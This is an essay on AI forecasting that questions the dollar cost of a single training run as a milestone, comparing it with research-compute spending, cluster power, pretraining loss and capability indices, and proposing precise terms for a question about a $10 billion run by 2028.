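Chips that serve customers can also make a model more capable. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more compute on a task, even beyond the most they used on any task in training. Part of what a company spends to make its models more capable is then counted in the cost of answering questions.

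A chip shortage is a weaker explanation for 2026. Colossus 2 alone could complete a 4 × 10^27 FLOP run in under three months, so companies that still did smaller runs mostly chose to.

Companies have also saved money by building several releases on one pretrained model. The three Claude Sonnet models in the table were released over eight months and have the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, released in April and June 2026, also have equal losses, at 0.250. Equal losses don't prove that two models share a pretraining run, but if they do, the company paid for that run only once.

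OpenAI's pretraining seems to have stalled for longer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came after pretraining. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens starting with GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for this.

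### How much better methods saved

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to a 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP run using 2024 methods, which would cost about $5 billion on rented H100s. Amodei's April 2024 forecast of $5–10 billion models by 2026 may therefore have been about right on how good the models would be, even though it was far too high on cost.

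That conclusion depends heavily on the rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress in pretraining alone by training small models on each year's public methods and datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At this slower rate, the equivalent run with 2024 methods would have cost only about $500 million.

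Several differences could explain the gap between the two rates. Ho and colleagues started from test scores, so their estimate can count gains from reinforcement learning as efficiency, which overlaps with the first explanation above. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and some methods help more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make a run four times as efficient at 10^25. Companies also have private methods and data that Patel and Han could not test.

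Companies can put these savings into a bigger run, as Amodei expected after DeepSeek-V3, but they also have a reason to wait. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that waits six months can train an equally good model with about 40% of the computation.

### The case against a dollar milestone

When a company keeps training the same model across releases, the cost of "one run" depends on where the counting starts. Suppose a company spends $600 million on pretraining and then $200 million on reinforcement learning for each of three releases, with each later release starting from the one before. The three models cost $800 million, $1 billion and $1.2 billion if all the training behind each one is counted, but $800 million, $200 million and $200 million if only new training is counted. The company has made a billion-dollar model only by the first count.

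Denain and Wu include both pretraining and post-training in a final run, but count a shared pretrained model only once. That rule works well for a company's total, but it doesn't determine how much of the shared cost belongs to any one model, and a cost milestone for a single run depends on that share.

Secrecy is a more practical objection, because a forecaster could be right about a $1 billion run and never find out.

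Cost also no longer predicts a model's capability well. The table compares earlier cost estimates with capability scores from Ho and colleagues, who found that the best score rises by about 0.55 a year.

| Model | Released | Estimated cost of run | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $79 million | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | a few tens of millions of dollars | 2.22 |
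| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $390 million | 2.09 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure; probably less compute than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as GPT-4.5 and cost roughly a tenth as much to train, but it scored higher, by a margin equal to about three months of progress at the usual pace. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by a similar margin, probably with a much smaller training run.

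The record cost of a single run is also a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Someone who used the record cost to predict AI's abilities would have expected progress to stall after July 2025.

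### The case for keeping it

A dollar figure still indicates who could attempt the largest runs. A $10 billion run would cost about 70 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, so it would be out of reach for a company of that size. Showing this with a figure in FLOP requires an assumption about chip prices.

Readers can also check a dollar forecast against a company's accounts. If a run takes a tenth of research compute, a $10 billion run requires $100 billion of spending on research compute. A forecaster who predicts the run therefore has to explain where the $100 billion will come from. Amodei's forecasts would have been easier to question in 2024 if he had stated what share of research compute a run would take.

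The milestone could become more informative again if pretraining costs resume their growth. Pretraining losses have been falling faster. Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast above, and Denain found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview. Some observers see Mythos as a return to large-scale pretraining.

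The losses alone don't support that reading. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic's best loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 without any known giant run, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Anthropic's run planned for January 2027 will be a better test. In autumn 2025, You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and the public evidence so far is consistent with that forecast.

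The cost of a single run is still worth forecasting as a measure of how much a company will stake on one model, but a cost forecast is a poor substitute for a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

### What else forecasters could use

| Measure | What it measures | Who can check it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly research compute | Money for developing all models | Auditors, where a company publishes accounts | Move costs between research and customer service |
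| Cluster power | Capacity of a site | Anyone with satellite images and permits | Announce capacity before it works |
| Total FLOP | Arithmetic used to train one model | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Divide the work among several models |
| Pretraining loss | Prediction of text before reinforcement learning | The developer, or an auditor with access | Make the loss worse without harming the product |
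| Capability index | Performance on many tests | Anyone who can use the model | Train for the tests or choose favourable settings |

For forecasts about money, yearly spending on research compute is the best replacement for the cost of a single run. It covers experiments and reinforcement learning, and nobody has to decide where a run begins. Denain and Wu found that stock-market filings were their best source, and more AI companies are preparing to list their shares. Companies still choose what to call research, so forecasters should check that the definition stays the same from year to year.

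Outsiders can observe a cluster's power more easily than the dollar cost of a run, because a company can't easily hide a gigawatt data centre. The computing speed of the largest systems has also grown steadily. A comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a post about AI forecasts, puts it at 7 × 10^18 FLOP a second in 2022, 10^20 in 2024 and 10^21 in 2026, which is growth of roughly 12 times every two years. But a site's capacity doesn't show how large a run it hosts.

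Total FLOP avoids the problem of changing prices but has most of the other weaknesses of dollar cost. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Anthropic's disclosure of how little computation most of its 2026 models took strengthens that warning. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters, since a developer might soon build a dangerous model on a smaller, unmonitored cluster.

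OpenAI's chief scientist prefers pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly draws on a model's ability to compress data, which is equivalent to predicting it. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, and the 0.732 loss of OpenAI's best internal model means about 48%. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

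A forecast like that is precise, but only for one company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

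Loss is also easy to manipulate if regulators use it as a limit. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one. Kaplan lists subtler methods, such as changing how training slows down at the end. Customers don't pay for low loss, so making the loss look worse costs a company almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if competent outside auditors enforce it.

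Even with a limit on loss, models could improve in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

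Capability indices include gains from every stage of training. The one from Ho and colleagues predicts a model's score on a test from three numbers:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which let them compare models that had no tests in common.

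The single scale hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test, for example, and several did worse than predicted on one that used images. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that nobody knows whether a one-point gain means the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes better error estimates for Epoch AI's index, but these don't answer Lewis's objection. Scores also depend on test settings, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one, which may favour Claude.

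Despite these problems, an index is the best of these measures for forecasting how capable models will be. Outsiders can repeat the tests on any public model, and a company can lower its score only by weakening its product or lying.

### A question about a $10 billion run

A forecasting question could avoid most of the earlier confusion by fixing its terms in advance:

> Will any organisation finish a training run with a computing cost of at least $10 billion by 31 December 2028, according to evidence published by 30 June 2029?

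| Term | Rule | Past dispute it would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Chip-hours multiplied by the average one-year contract price for that chip in the month training began, even if the developer owns the chips | Whether Amodei's forecasts referred to a run, a cluster or a research budget |
| Start | The first pretraining step, but no more than 24 months before training ended | Whether DeepSeek's R1 cost $294,000 or $5.9 million |
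| Included work | Pretraining and post-training, including the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning | Whether a low price for a reasoning model covers all of its training |
| Excluded work | Experiments, abandoned attempts, other models, data purchases and staff | Whether two attempts at GPT-5 could add up to a billion-dollar run |
| Finish | The end of training, even if the model is never released | Whether to date GPT-4 to August 2022 or March 2023 |
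| Source | The developer's own chip-hours, if an auditor has confirmed them; otherwise Epoch AI's central estimate | Whether the Cisco president's $3–5 billion counts as evidence |

If Epoch AI publishes only chip-hours, the judge would multiply them by the contract price. For a chip without a published price, the judge would use the price of the most similar chip on the market. Fixing the month matters because contract prices can rise sharply within half a year, as the H100's did. The 24-month limit prevents a company from reaching $10 billion by updating the same model for many years.

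Naming a source would also have helped with Grok. Transformer reported that some people thought xAI had completed a 10^27 FLOP run, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. Under these rules, Epoch AI's central estimate would apply unless xAI released audited figures.

Forecasters could disagree about whether a single training run will cost $10 billion by the end of 2028. If the record cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since Grok 4, it would reach $10 billion in December 2028. If growth at that rate only resumes now, from $490 million, the largest run at the end of 2028 will cost about $3 billion. The record has been flat for more than a year, so a $10 billion run probably won't happen by then.

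The rules can't force companies to disclose anything, so a "no" would mean only that nobody had documented such a run. A platform could reduce this problem by also asking whether any AI company will report at least $100 billion of research compute for 2028. It could resolve that question from published accounts even if the cost of every run stayed secret.
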